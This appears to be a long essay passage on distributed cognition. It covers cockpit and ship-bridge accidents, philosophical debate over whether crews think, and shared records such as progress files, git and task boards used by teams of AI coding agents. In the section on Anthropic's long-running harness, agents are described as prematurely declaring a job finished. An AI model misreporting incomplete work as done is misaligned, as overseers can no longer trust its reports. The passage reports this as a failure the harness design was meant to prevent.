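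An analyst in Hutchins's tradition would accept all of this and look more closely at how the speeds were represented. The crew had to compare them as digits, on paper and in speech, where 225 and 265 differ by one character. If the speeds were two markers on the rim of an airspeed dial, a pilot would probably see the 40-knot gap without reading either number. No one has tested that on this task. The bureau also looked well beyond the two pilots, at the airline's manuals and the regulations on acceleration, so its approach is closer to distributed cognition than advocates of distributed cognition sometimes suggest.

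### Why crews miss errors in calculated speeds

Henriqson, a Brazilian researcher, studied the calculation of take-off speeds for a doctorate at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul. The resulting thesis, *Analysis of joint cognitive systems* (2010), sorts failures in the calculation into 12 types. In 2011 Henriqson and three colleagues published a paper based on the same research, for which they read procedures, observed flights, interviewed pilots and analysed 22 events in which the calculation had gone wrong. Like Hutchins, they took the cockpit as their unit of analysis, but they were looking for weak points in the procedure, while Hutchins had described one that works.

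They identified four, and the Melbourne flight offers an illustration of each:

- Representations in the cockpit are always partial. The weight on the flight plan carried no trace of where it had come from.
- Some steps need interpretation. A temperature of 74°C is a warning only to a pilot who knows what is normal for that weight and runway.
- People and equipment do not coordinate in one standard order. The ATSB likewise observed that crews often do tasks in parallel, or in a different order from the manual, because information arrives when it arrives.
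- The safeguards are accurate but inadequate. The green dot check had a tolerance of 2 knots, and a difference of 40 got through.

Henriqson and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses lie in the interactions between pilots and equipment, and treat both as equal contributors to the result. This is a useful corrective to blaming whoever pressed the wrong key, but treating them equally obscures the fact that the pilots, unlike the laptop, could have questioned whether 262.9 was plausible. Because all 22 events were failures, the study cannot show how often crews catch the same errors. The NTSB's accident figures have the same limitation.

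Connecting the laptop to the aircraft's computer would have prevented the Melbourne accident, because nobody would have had to type the weight. But every figure in the cockpit would then come from one weight, so the green dot check would always pass, even if the ground staff had sent the crew a wrong weight. A better design would keep the connection and add a check that does not depend on the paperwork, such as measuring the aircraft's acceleration on the runway.

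### Air France 447: controls the other pilot could not easily see

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense air pressure. The A330 has three, and its computers compare the readings so that one bad probe does not mislead the crew. The BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. Because all three were the same kind and in the same cloud, one cause could disable them all. The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent and disconnected the autopilot, which left two co-pilots to fly by hand at night while the captain was resting. The speed readings became valid again within about a minute.

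By then the pilot flying had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. Each Airbus pilot flies with a small sidestick on the outer side of the seat, and moving one stick does not move the other. His inputs therefore went to the flight computers without his colleague being able to see them easily. The colleague could see only the results on his own instruments, such as the nose angle and the altitude. He noticed the climb and told the pilot flying to go back down. The pilot flying agreed and eased the climb, but did not end it, and soon pulled back again.

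The crew had a check that did not depend on the probes. Under the procedure for unreliable speed, pilots set a known nose angle and a known thrust, which together give a safe speed. Gyroscopes measure the nose angle without using air pressure. But neither pilot called for the procedure, though they had said aloud that they had lost the speeds. Crews commonly notice a problem without understanding it. Researchers who categorised 31 accidents and serious incidents with unreliable airspeed found that crews usually detected the anomaly, but in roughly 30% of those cases did not understand the problem.

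The stall warning might also have alerted the crew. It sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped as the stall worsened, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data the warning relied on. When the pilot flying lowered the nose a little, the data became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who took the warning at face value would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

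The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had to work out what was happening from instruments that seemed to contradict one another, without knowing what the pilot flying was doing with his stick. Less than a minute before the impact, the pilot flying mentioned that he had been holding the stick fully back for some time. The captain told him not to climb, and the other co-pilot asked for the controls. Earlier, that co-pilot had taken control with the button on his stick, and the pilot flying had taken it back almost at once. Neither had announced it.

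The BEA's findings on cause concern the crew's inappropriate control inputs, their failure to connect the lost speeds with the procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall. The BEA also remarked that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's inputs. In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit and Airbus Flight Control Design*, a discussion on the gCaptain forum for mariners, one contributor gives that point much more weight. Using Hutchins's idea of information passing through a system, the contributor argues that in a cockpit with linked control yokes the other pilot can see that the pilot flying is pulling back.

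Linked controls would have given the captain and the co-pilot the missing fact minutes earlier, but would not necessarily have saved the flight. In February 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop with linked control columns pulled back into a stall near Buffalo, and the first officer did not correct him, even though her column moved with his. Being able to notice a colleague's action is not always enough to catch an error, because a pilot who does not realise that the aircraft is stalling may see nothing wrong with pulling back.

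### USS *John S. McCain*: a handover nobody noticed

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic. The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the engines. The commanding officer saw that he was having difficulty and ordered the crew to transfer engine control to the station beside the helmsman's. The crew unintentionally transferred steering control as well. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

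The ship could still be steered, but only from the neighbouring station, and the sailor there did not know this. The helmsman had been holding slight right rudder to keep the ship straight. When control moved to the neighbouring station, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. When the commanding officer ordered a lower speed, the sailor at that station slowed only one of the two propellers, because their controls were not linked, and the ship turned left faster. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died.

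The crucial representation was the ship's software record of which station had the steering. The touchscreens did not show it clearly enough for a crew under pressure to notice that it had changed. On a bridge with a single wheel, everyone can see who is steering. When air traffic controllers hand over a paper flight strip, both know that responsibility has passed. Here the crew moved control by touching a screen, which looked much like the other adjustments the sailors were making.

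A handover that both stations had to confirm would have caught the mistake, but the crew was using the steering system in a backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take control without the other's agreement. The crew also did not fully follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, and did not warn nearby ships.

The helmsman's report also misled the bridge. He knew that his wheel was not responding, but he reported that the ship had lost steering, which ruled out the possibility that another station had control. The officers who then acted on a steering failure were all relying on his report, so their agreement added no evidence. If he had said "My wheel is not responding," he would have left open the question of which station had control.

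The NTSB's 2019 report gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the backup manual mode and the crew's loss of awareness as contributing factors, and found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the errors more likely. The Navy later decided to return to physical throttles. Because the investigators had already examined the screens, the handover and the training together, a distributed-cognition analysis adds little to their account of the causes. Its main uses here are to compare the bridge with other workplaces and to draw attention to the wording of the helmsman's report.

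### Habits from another machine

Several of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had a different steering system, and the Navy found they lacked enough training on the destroyer's. Pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft face a similar difficulty. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015) studied it in *How a cockpit forgets speeds*, a reply to Hutchins's paper on landing speeds and to the paper by Henriqson and colleagues.

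Researchers recorded pilots thinking aloud, sat in on debriefings after their twice-yearly simulator assessments, and had pilots watch recordings of their own simulator flights and explain their actions. They found that a considerable part of flying consists of sequences of movements learned as a whole, which they call flows or "kinetic melodies". These became visible when pilots switched between aircraft, because the layout of one cockpit could trigger the sequence for another.

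On this account, a crew can forget a speed even if the card and the markers are in good order. If finding or setting a speed is one movement in a learned sequence, a pilot who slips into the sequence for a different aircraft may skip it without noticing. Roth and colleagues conclude that Hutchins and Henriqson both left out something essential by describing the cockpit mainly in terms of the information passing between its parts. They also doubt that stored mental patterns can explain skill, since a professional golfer and an amateur could have the same pattern in mind and would still swing differently.

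Hutchins had already criticized his own book for neglecting the navigators' hands. The two accounts can therefore be combined. The markers explain how a speed stays available, and the flows explain whether a pilot's hand and eye go to it. There is better evidence that flows exist than that they play a part in accidents. Pilots who explain a recording afterwards may give reasons they did not have at the time, and pilots in a simulator assessment are trying hard not to slip.

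The idea also fits some of the three accidents better than others. It suits the *McCain*, whose borrowed sailors had learned their routines at another console. It explains less about Melbourne, where the pilots' error was a wrong number rather than a wrong movement. They flew one type of A330 and two of A340, and this experience had made too wide a range of weights look normal to them.

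## Whether a crew can be said to think

Investigators traced a wrong weight through the Melbourne cockpit without having to decide whether the cockpit as a whole had believed or remembered anything. Hutchins does use such words for whole crews. Blomberg lists the abilities that *Cognition in the Wild* credits to the navigation team and its tools. They include perception, remembering, self-reflection, catching errors and confirmation bias. Descriptions like these can make any of three claims:

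- The method claim is that researchers explain a crew's work better if they describe the crew and its equipment as one cognitive system.
- The crew-property claim is that the crew and its equipment have cognitive properties that none of the members has.
- The crew-mind claim is that the crew literally has a mind, with thoughts of its own.

Mark Perry, whom Blomberg quotes, regards distributed cognition only as a tool for analysing systems, not as "a true description of activity". Hutchins goes further, although Blomberg finds him not entirely consistent. Blomberg notes that when Hutchins addresses the question directly, he denies that words such as "remembering" are only metaphors when he applies them to crews.

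### The argument for crew properties

Put in steps, the argument for the crew-property claim runs as follows:

1. Thinking is computation, in which a system creates, transforms and passes on representations.
2. A crew and its equipment carry out a computation of this kind.
3. Whether a process counts as thinking depends on what its parts do, and not on whether they are inside a head.
4. The crew's computation is therefore thinking, and the crew as a whole does it.
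5. Some properties of this thinking, such as its accuracy, belong to no single member.

The best-supported part of the argument is that crews compute, as the fix cycle and the landing speeds illustrate. Even opponents of the crew-property claim accept this much. According to Blomberg, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa see distributed cognition as a theory of "naturally occurring computation", and Robert Rupert allows that such groups may act as computational systems "of a sort".

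The step that identifies thinking with computation is weaker. Many cognitive scientists believe that all thinking is computation, but the argument depends on the reverse, that all computation of this kind is thinking. A satellite receiver also computes a ship's position. If the harbour team thinks because it computes a fix, the receiver apparently thinks too. Someone who finds that absurd could add that people must take part in the computation, but they would then have to explain why this makes the team itself a thinker rather than just a group of thinkers.

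The step about location resembles what Andy Clark and David Chalmers call the parity principle. It holds that if something in the world does a job that we would call part of thinking had it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. A pilot who kept 152 knots in mind until the aircraft slowed down would be remembering it, and a speed bug set at 152 does the same job. But the two are alike only when described roughly. Hearing a radio frequency can make a pilot forget the speed, but it doesn't affect the bug. A pilot can also recall a memorized speed while looking out of the window. In a description detailed enough to include these differences, the bug and the memory are different kinds of process, and the parity principle doesn't specify how detailed the description should be.

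A crew has many properties that none of its members has, but most of them prove little. If three lookouts each independently judge another ship's heading correctly 70% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 78% of the time. No lookout is that accurate, but anyone who knows the three individual rates and the voting rule can calculate the result. The rearranged arithmetic on the *Palau* is a harder case because probably nobody had designed the whole arrangement, but Hutchins still explains it through what individual sailors did to make their own tasks easier. The claim that crews have properties of their own is therefore true if it means that a crew can do things its members cannot do alone. Neither example shows that a crew has properties that its members, their tools and their interactions together cannot explain.

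Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that a group's achievement doesn't show that the group itself thinks. When we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about one outcome, even if no member could have done so alone. Four people can carry a piano downstairs that none of them could carry alone, without the group being a fifth carrier. On this view, the sailors can likewise find the ship's position together without the crew being an additional thinker.

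Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, defend the opposite view. They argue from studies of groups that some particular abilities, such as memory and problem solving, belong to groups as well as to individuals, and they avoid any general test of what counts as cognitive. The cockpit suits this approach because the way its crew retains the speeds meets Hutchins's definition of memory. Ludwig's reasoning still applies, because two pilots with a card and a dial could retain the speeds without a further agent. The disagreement is then over whether "the cockpit remembered" adds anything to a full account of what the pilots and instruments did.

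Some abilities that seem to belong to a group may belong to individuals who can use them only with other people. *Group-Level Cognition* distinguishes the claim that groups have a psychology from a claim about the psychology of individuals in groups, and finds that recent work has confused the two. The pilot who missed the end of a clearance is an example of the individual kind, because he needed a colleague to supply the missing words but the understanding was his own.

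### Causing a thought and being part of it

Adams and Aizawa also object that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Spectacles help a navigator read a chart, but few people would say the spectacles think. Adams and Aizawa believe that all processes with the distinctive marks of cognition happen in brains. Blomberg notes that they present this as a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise.

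Applied to the bridge, their objection distinguishes the lines on the chart from the plotter's knowledge of where the ship is. If the plotter left the room, the lines would still cross at the right point, but nobody would know the position. A defender of Hutchins can reply that the plotter would not know it without the chart either. This shows that the chart is necessary, but the electric light on the bridge is also necessary, and that does not make the light part of the thinking.

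Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, takes a middle position that avoids much of this dispute. As Blomberg describes it, Giere calls the navigation team a cognitive system because it produces knowledge, and because "cognition" is a specialists' word that scientists may define as they like. He won't say that the team believes or remembers anything, since those are everyday words for what people do. On his account, the knowledge of the ship's position is in the plotter's head, and perhaps in one or two other people's.

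Rupert holds instead that thinking happens inside people but depends on their surroundings far more than psychologists had expected. A researcher who accepts this would still have to study the chart, the telephone and the speed card, and could make almost all the same observations as Hutchins.

### Whether the vocabulary adds anything

Blomberg reports a further objection, which he traces to Latour and the sociologist Graham Button, who both reviewed Hutchins's book. Even if cognitive scientists are free to redefine cognition, calling a navigation team cognitive may be arbitrary and redundant, because the social sciences already have ways of studying organised work. On this view, Hutchins's account of the fix cycle would still explain how the sailors find their position if its cognitive terms were removed.

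The research on control rooms supports the objection. Heath and Luff worked in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their actions understandable to one another. They found how staff on the Underground overhear each other, and they did not need to describe the room as a computer to do so.

Cognitive vocabulary is more useful when a researcher compares different kinds of work. Hutchins used Marr's levels to show that a Navy plotter and a Micronesian navigator solve the same problem with different representations. He also treated belief as activity in a network, which let him simulate what happens when people talk earlier or later. Both uses support the claim about method without requiring a crew to have a mind.

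Miłkowski and Wachowski (2022), in *Hutchins w obronie interdyscyplinarnych badań nad poznaniem*, an article in Polish, defend the approach on similar grounds. They value it because it gives anthropologists and cognitive scientists a common method that combines observation in real workplaces with the rigour of computational models, and because it drops the assumption that researchers must explain thinking from the individual alone. They admit that few people would treat a sign or a gesture as simply equivalent to a mental representation, and that there is no general agreement that a group's joint work on a problem is a cognitive activity. Their defence can succeed even if crews do not have minds.

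### Whether people become just another medium

Halverson rejects the complaint that describing people and artifacts in the same terms denies people their humanity. Miłkowski and Wachowski's account of the dispute between Latour and Hutchins shows why the complaint arises and how Hutchins answers it.

Latour welcomed Hutchins's book because he thought it dissolved individual psychology. He compared the thinking person to a well-organised manager's desk, which is empty because the manager has delegated everything to other people or things. He was disappointed that Hutchins still hoped for a better psychology of individuals. Hutchins answered that he had never wanted to empty the person out. He thought some cognitive events happen inside people, and he wanted to connect those events with their surroundings. He expected the mind's contents to differ from what psychologists had imagined.

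This answer fits the cases better than Latour's desk does. A sailor who pictures bearings as directions catches errors that one who reads only digits would miss, and an account that left out what the bearing taker understands could not explain why. In 1995 Hutchins said little about such inner processes. Miłkowski and Wachowski report from private correspondence that, as cognitive science has advanced, he has moved away from his early agnosticism about what brains do.

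### Where a crew's mind would end

If a crew has a mind, we should be able to say what belongs to it. Hutchins places the boundaries of a cognitive system where the flow of information drops. Blomberg tests this rule on the navigation team and finds such a drop within the team, on the telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the chart table.

This connection carries little information. A bearing is one of 360 whole numbers, or about 8.5 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Three bearings come to about 25 bits every three minutes. By contrast, the plotter at the chart table sees the whole chart and continuously adjusts the hoey by eye and hand. The rule would therefore place the sailor and the sight on the wing in one system, and the people around the chart in another.

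Hutchins has since suggested that intelligent systems of every size consist of densely connected regions with sparser connections between them. On this view, a sparse connection within a navigation team, such as a telephone line, is normal. But if sparse connections occur inside systems as well as around them, they don't show where a system ends. An analyst can still choose a boundary that suits the question, such as how the ship finds its position. That is enough to support the claim about method, but it is hard to regard a mind as real if its boundary depends on the researcher's question.

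Blomberg tentatively suggests that it would make more sense to treat a crew as an agent with a mind of its own if it computed with representations that none of its members had in mind. Neither the fix cycle nor the setting of the speed bugs is a clear example, because a sailor reads or hears every number before it reaches the chart, and pilots read each speed.

The *John S. McCain* collision comes closer to a case of a ship knowing something its crew did not, because the software's record of which station had the steering affected how the system worked, and nobody on the bridge had it in mind. But the simplest explanation is that a computer stored a fact and the sailors did not notice it. Saying that the ship knew this fact would add nothing to the explanation and would make the collision sound stranger than it was.

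### One person with a notebook, or a crew with no centre

Clark and Chalmers (1998) illustrate their theory of the extended mind with Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They cite Hutchins's work as research in the same spirit, and many philosophers have since treated the two views as one.

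Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, names two differences between extended mind and distributed cognition. Extended mind is a claim about thinking that crosses the boundary of the skin, while distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking, including what happens among the parts of one brain. Extended mind also starts from a centre, the person or the brain, from which the mind extends. Hutchins assumes no centre, so a system may turn out to have one, several or none.

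A navigator who plots alone resembles Otto, since one person writes the bearings and uses them, and both theories describe the case well. In the harbour team, the recorder writes the log and the plotter uses it, so neither matches Otto, who does both. Clark and Chalmers require, among other things, that Otto automatically trust what he finds in the notebook. A good plotter instead checks each bearing in the log against the one predicted from the projected position. The log therefore fits poorly as an extension of the plotter's mind, though it is clearly part of how the team works.

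Hutchins and his colleagues recorded a similar case in a Boeing 787 simulator while tracking both pilots' eyes. More than 30 minutes before landing, the first officer was reading a chart of the arrival route and said that after one waypoint, HELNS, they would go to Battle Ground. While he spoke, his eyes moved down the route from one point to the next. The captain was already looking at the blank space on the computer screen where the next waypoint belonged. The first officer then turned to the same space to type in the waypoint.

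Someone who starts from individuals would describe two extended minds, one including the chart and the other including the screen, communicating through a sentence. Hutchins describes one activity in which each pilot's attention complements the other's. The recording is good evidence that the captain anticipated his colleague's next action, but it doesn't establish which description is right, because both predict the same eye movements.

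### What Hutchins changed

Hutchins argued in his book that cognitive scientists had made a category error by mistaking the properties of a person working with others and with tools for the properties of what is inside the person. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he admits that this claim requires an account of how such properties arise from interaction, and that the book's account was "profoundly incomplete", with almost nothing about the navigators' bodies.

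To fill the gap, he went back to his video and distinguished five ways in which navigators represent a line of position:

- They look at the chart and imagine the line.
- They draw it with a finger in the air, about half a metre above the chart.
- They trace it with a finger on or just above the paper.
- They lay the arm of the hoey roughly where the line would go.
- They set the hoey exactly and draw the line in pencil.

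Only the pencil line is officially part of the job. The others let the navigators try out landmarks for the next fix with little effort, and a colleague can see all of them except the purely imagined line. Hutchins treats these movements as thinking, not as outward signs of it. Adams and Aizawa could reply that a finger on the chart causes the navigator's next idea without being part of it. Hutchins's reanalysis of how the plotter discovered the missing deviation does not rule out this reply, because he concedes that the processes behind the final step are hidden.

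In his 2013 article, Edwin Hutchins moves from crews to what he calls cultural ecosystems, the networks of practices, tools and ways of speaking that particular crews draw on. One of his examples is a queue. People standing in line record the order in which they arrived, and the record updates when someone is served and leaves. Each customer needs to know only who is directly in front, but the queue stores the whole sequence. Storing the sequence is a property of the group and its arrangement, though one would have to use the word "mind" very loosely to say that the queue has one.

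In the same article, Hutchins says that the distributed perspective makes no empirical claims, and that no experiment could prove or disprove it. This means the method claim cannot be refuted, because a way of looking can be useful or useless but not false. It also means the perspective cannot be evidence for the crew-mind claim, which is a claim about the world. His statement in the book that a crew literally remembers needs separate support, which his later work does not provide.

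### Awareness in people or in the system

Engineers who study human performance have had a more practical version of the same dispute, about situation awareness, or knowing what is going on around you. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined it as a person perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. She measures it by stopping a simulation at random moments, blanking the displays and asking each operator questions about the situation.

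In 2006 Neville Stanton and his colleagues in Britain proposed that awareness belongs to a whole system, including its equipment. Each person or device holds its own part, which may differ from the others but has to be compatible with them. Stanton's group doesn't aim for everyone to share the same awareness, and studies how information passes among the people and devices. Endsley objects that a display can hold information but cannot understand it.

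Endsley also thinks that team members need only the awareness that their own jobs require, so neither side would fault a bearing taker for not knowing the ship's projected position. The two sides disagree about equipment such as the altitude alerter. Suppose both pilots have forgotten the altitude to which the controller cleared them, and the alerter sounds as they approach it. On the system view, the cockpit still held the altitude and passed it on in time, whereas on Endsley's view nobody was aware of it until the alerter sounded.

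Both descriptions are accurate, but a test based on only one could miss part of what happened. Questioning the pilots would reveal their lapse, and mapping the cockpit's information would show that the alerter compensated for it. If the alerter had failed, the aircraft would have flown through its assigned altitude. A designer who counts the alerter's setting as awareness might therefore overestimate how safe the crew would be without it.

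Stanton and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the whole system had lost situation awareness in the Air France 447 accident, and disputed the idea that the pilots had simply lost theirs. Describing the accident this way draws attention to the sidesticks, the stall warning and the blocked probes, all of which the BEA had also examined. But a full account of the accident must also include what the pilot flying understood. He knew that he was holding his stick back, but did not understand that the aircraft had stalled.

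### What depends on the answer

Most of the advice that follows from studies of crews, such as checking a weight against an independent source or making it obvious who has the steering, would be the same whether or not a crew can think, because it is based on what people can see, hear and compare.

Vocabulary matters more when dividing work between people and machines. Blomberg (2011), in *Conceptions of Cognition for Cognitive Engineering*, asks what designers gain and lose when they describe human and technical components in the same cognitive terms. Shared terms make it easy to see that a card, a speed bug and a pilot's memory can all hold a speed. They also make it easy to assume that one can replace another, so a designer might conclude that a mouse click is equivalent to a pencil mark on a flight strip. Blomberg recommends using "cognition" broadly but without much theoretical weight,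 mainly for practical reasons. He thinks the philosophical debate has shown that the skin and skull are not special boundaries in themselves, but doubts that it has shown where the true boundaries lie.

In practice, investigators spread responsibility for mistakes without supposing that groups have minds, though it might seem that if the cockpit made the error at Melbourne, neither pilot did. The NTSB gave the Navy's lack of oversight as the probable cause of the *McCain* collision, and an organisation can fail to supervise its ships whether or not it has beliefs.

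## Shared records for AI model workers with limited context

Engineers who divide a long job among AI models face many of the same problems as a navigation team. A language model works from what it learned in training and from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at one time. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats choosing what goes into the window as an engineering problem.

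The research assistant that Anthropic released in 2025 had a context window of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. A model that writes software can fill this on one long job, because every file it opens and every error message it receives takes up space. When the window is full, the harness (the program that runs the model and feeds it text) has to shorten or discard some of the text, or start a new session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares working across sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

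A bounded-context model worker is an instance of a model that does one part of a task and sees only the text in its own context window, which is its horizon of observation. Developers usually call it an agent if it can also use tools, for example to search the web or run code. The worker is like a pilot who has just woken from a rest, except that the pilot can ask a colleague what has happened, while the worker cannot question a session that has ended.

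The idea of dividing a problem among workers with limited context is older than these AI systems. Ought, a non-profit research lab, used the term "factored cognition" for splitting a hard question into parts that separate people or machines answer without seeing the whole. Around 2019 it ran relay experiments in which programmers worked on a puzzle one after another, for about ten minutes each, and passed on only their code and written notes.

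### The ship's records and the project's records

A team of model workers that builds software keeps records much like those of navigators and pilots:

| Ship or cockpit | Software project | What matches | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing log | Progress file, where each session notes what it did | One worker writes an entry and another reads it later | Every log entry has the same form, but a progress file may be free prose |
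| Posted speed card | Plan or list of features that every worker can read | Someone prepared it before the busy period | Pilots cannot alter a printed card, but a worker can edit the list |
| Chart | The code as it stands | It holds the current state of the work, and each result goes onto it | A bad bearing makes a large triangle, but faulty code can look normal until someone runs a test |
| Telephone circuit | Messages and summaries between workers | They carry a result without the view behind it | Everyone on the circuit hears a bearing, but often only one worker reads a message |

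Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, review ways of moving work out of the model and into stored notes, reusable instructions and fixed message formats. They take their main idea from Donald Norman. A shopping list lets people recognise the items instead of recalling them, and Zhou and colleagues argue that a searchable store of notes does the same for a model. Hutchins made a similar argument about speed bugs. The paper also mentions distributed and extended cognition, but takes from them only the lesson that the boundary between a model and its surroundings is a design choice that affects performance.

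Wedel (2025), in *Contextual Memory Intelligence*, cites Hutchins and finds that distributed cognition describes how people and objects remember together but gives designers of digital systems no plan to build from. Wedel proposes a plan for a system that stores the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions. The matches between objects in the table, such as the bearing log and the progress file, are inferred from how people and models use them.

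*Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) describes two analysts at a shared display who communicate by speech, gaze, pointing and body position. The AI workers in the systems described below exchange only text, so a written record has to supply what a crew would learn by overhearing a call or noticing a glance.

### Summaries, files, boards and code

When a model's context window fills up, the simplest way to continue is compaction, in which the model summarises the window and the harness replaces the original text with the summary. Anthropic found that compaction doesn't always give the next session clear instructions. In 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, recommended a separate model dedicated to compressing the history into key details, events and decisions. He said this was hard to get right and that Cognition had trained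 a smaller model to do it.

Compaction requires choosing what to keep before knowing what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls such choices irreversible unless the system also stores the original. Losses can also accumulate when each summary is made from the one before. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each summary, to use an invented figure, it would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five summaries and a 35% chance of surviving ten. A plotter who reads the bearing log avoids this problem because the log keeps the recorder's original entry.

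Files give model workers the same advantage. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Anthropic's research assistant, in which a lead worker divides a question among several others that search the web in parallel. The lead first saves its plan outside its context window, in case the software running it cuts off older text. The article also recommends that, for some results, such as code or reports, the searching workers save their output to a file and send the lead only a reference to it. This avoids what Anthropic calls a "game of telephone", in which each retelling changes the message.

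Anthropic's later service, Managed Agents, keeps a complete log of each session. The log is append-only, meaning that the harness adds events at the end and never changes earlier ones. A model can reread any slice of it, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. A log can become too long for a model to read at once. If 2,000 sessions each added 200 tokens to a shared log, it would reach 400,000 tokens, twice the context window of the 2025 research assistant. A worker therefore has to read such a log in parts and needs a way to find the right one. The booklet of speed cards makes the right part easy to find by giving each weight its own page.

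A shared board lists the tasks and who is doing each one. It can be a single file or a folder with one file for each task. It is meant to keep two workers from doing the same task, and it usually includes little about their progress.

The code is also a record. Most projects use git, a program that stores every version of a set of files and combines changes from different people. It works as both chart and log, since it holds the current state of the work and the history of changes. Each change, or commit, carries a short message from whoever made it. A new worker can read the recent messages, look at the code and restore an earlier version if something has broken.

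Working systems combine several of these methods. In the harness from November 2025, when the task was to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the first session wrote a list of more than 200 features, each marked as failing. It also wrote a progress file and a setup script, and made the first commit. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress, then leaves the code in good order with notes for the next session.

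Anthropic designed these records to prevent two failures. A worker with only a general instruction tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished. The long list of failing features shows each new session what remains to be built.

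Anthropic kept the structured files in a later design, which divides the work among a planner, a generator that builds the software and an evaluator that grades it. InfoQ (2026) reports runs of five to fifteen rounds that sometimes took up to four hours. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* says someone can build a working version of the pattern in an evening with a short script and one structured file, and that most of what the large companies have added makes it recoverable, secure and observable.

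### A compiler by sixteen workers

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published one of the clearest accounts of a whole team. Early in 2026 he set 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a system with no supervising worker and no messages between workers. They coordinated only through the files they shared. One session went roughly like this:

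1. The harness starts a worker with an empty window in its own isolated copy of the project and gives it a standard set of instructions.
2. The worker reads the project's guides and progress files, which Carlini told every worker to update often.
3. It picks a task and claims it by adding a small text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two workers claim the same task, git forces the second to choose another.
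4. It writes code and runs the tests. The test program prints only a few lines and saves the details to a file, with the word ERROR and the reason on one line so that a text search finds both.
5. It fetches the other workers' changes, combines them with its own, sends the result to the shared copy and deletes its claim.
6. The session ends, and the harness starts another.

A worker that got stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches. The next session could not have learned about these failures from the code alone, but it could use the document to avoid repeating them.

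Over two weeks, the team ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its output ran less efficiently than GCC's. Late in the project, new features frequently broke existing ones until Carlini added stricter automatic tests.

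The shared folder worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each worker could claim a different one. The kernel was harder because it is one large program. Every worker hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 workers achieved no more than one.

Carlini solved this with a new test and left the shared folder as it was. The test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the team's compiler. If the kernel then ran, the fault was not in the files compiled by the team's compiler. As an invented example, suppose the compiler mishandles 10 files out of 1,000. A worker who tries all 1,000 meets the same faults as everyone else. A worker who tries a random 100 meets one fault on average and has about a 35% chance of meeting none (0.9¹⁰). Different workers therefore find different bugs. The method missed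 pairs of files that failed only in combination, and the team needed another technique to find those.

### The case against splitting work

Separate tests are easy to divide because no worker's answer depends on another's. Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that most real tasks don't divide so easily. His example is a copy of *Flappy Bird*, a simple game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker, assigned the background, misunderstands and makes scenery in the style of *Super Mario Bros.* Another builds a bird that moves wrongly. A third worker then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

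Giving both workers the original request does not fully solve this, because in practice the request grows out of a long conversation, and any detail in that conversation may affect what a part should look like. Even if both workers read all of it, neither can see what the other is doing, so the bird and the background may still come out in different styles. Yan drew two principles from this. Workers should share their full history, not just individual messages, and designers should remember that every action contains unstated decisions, which may conflict with another worker's. He concluded that one worker should normally do the whole job in sequence, with the history compressed if it becomes too long.

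Yan also described a failure between two models. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model explain a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because the explanation was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, one model more often did both steps.

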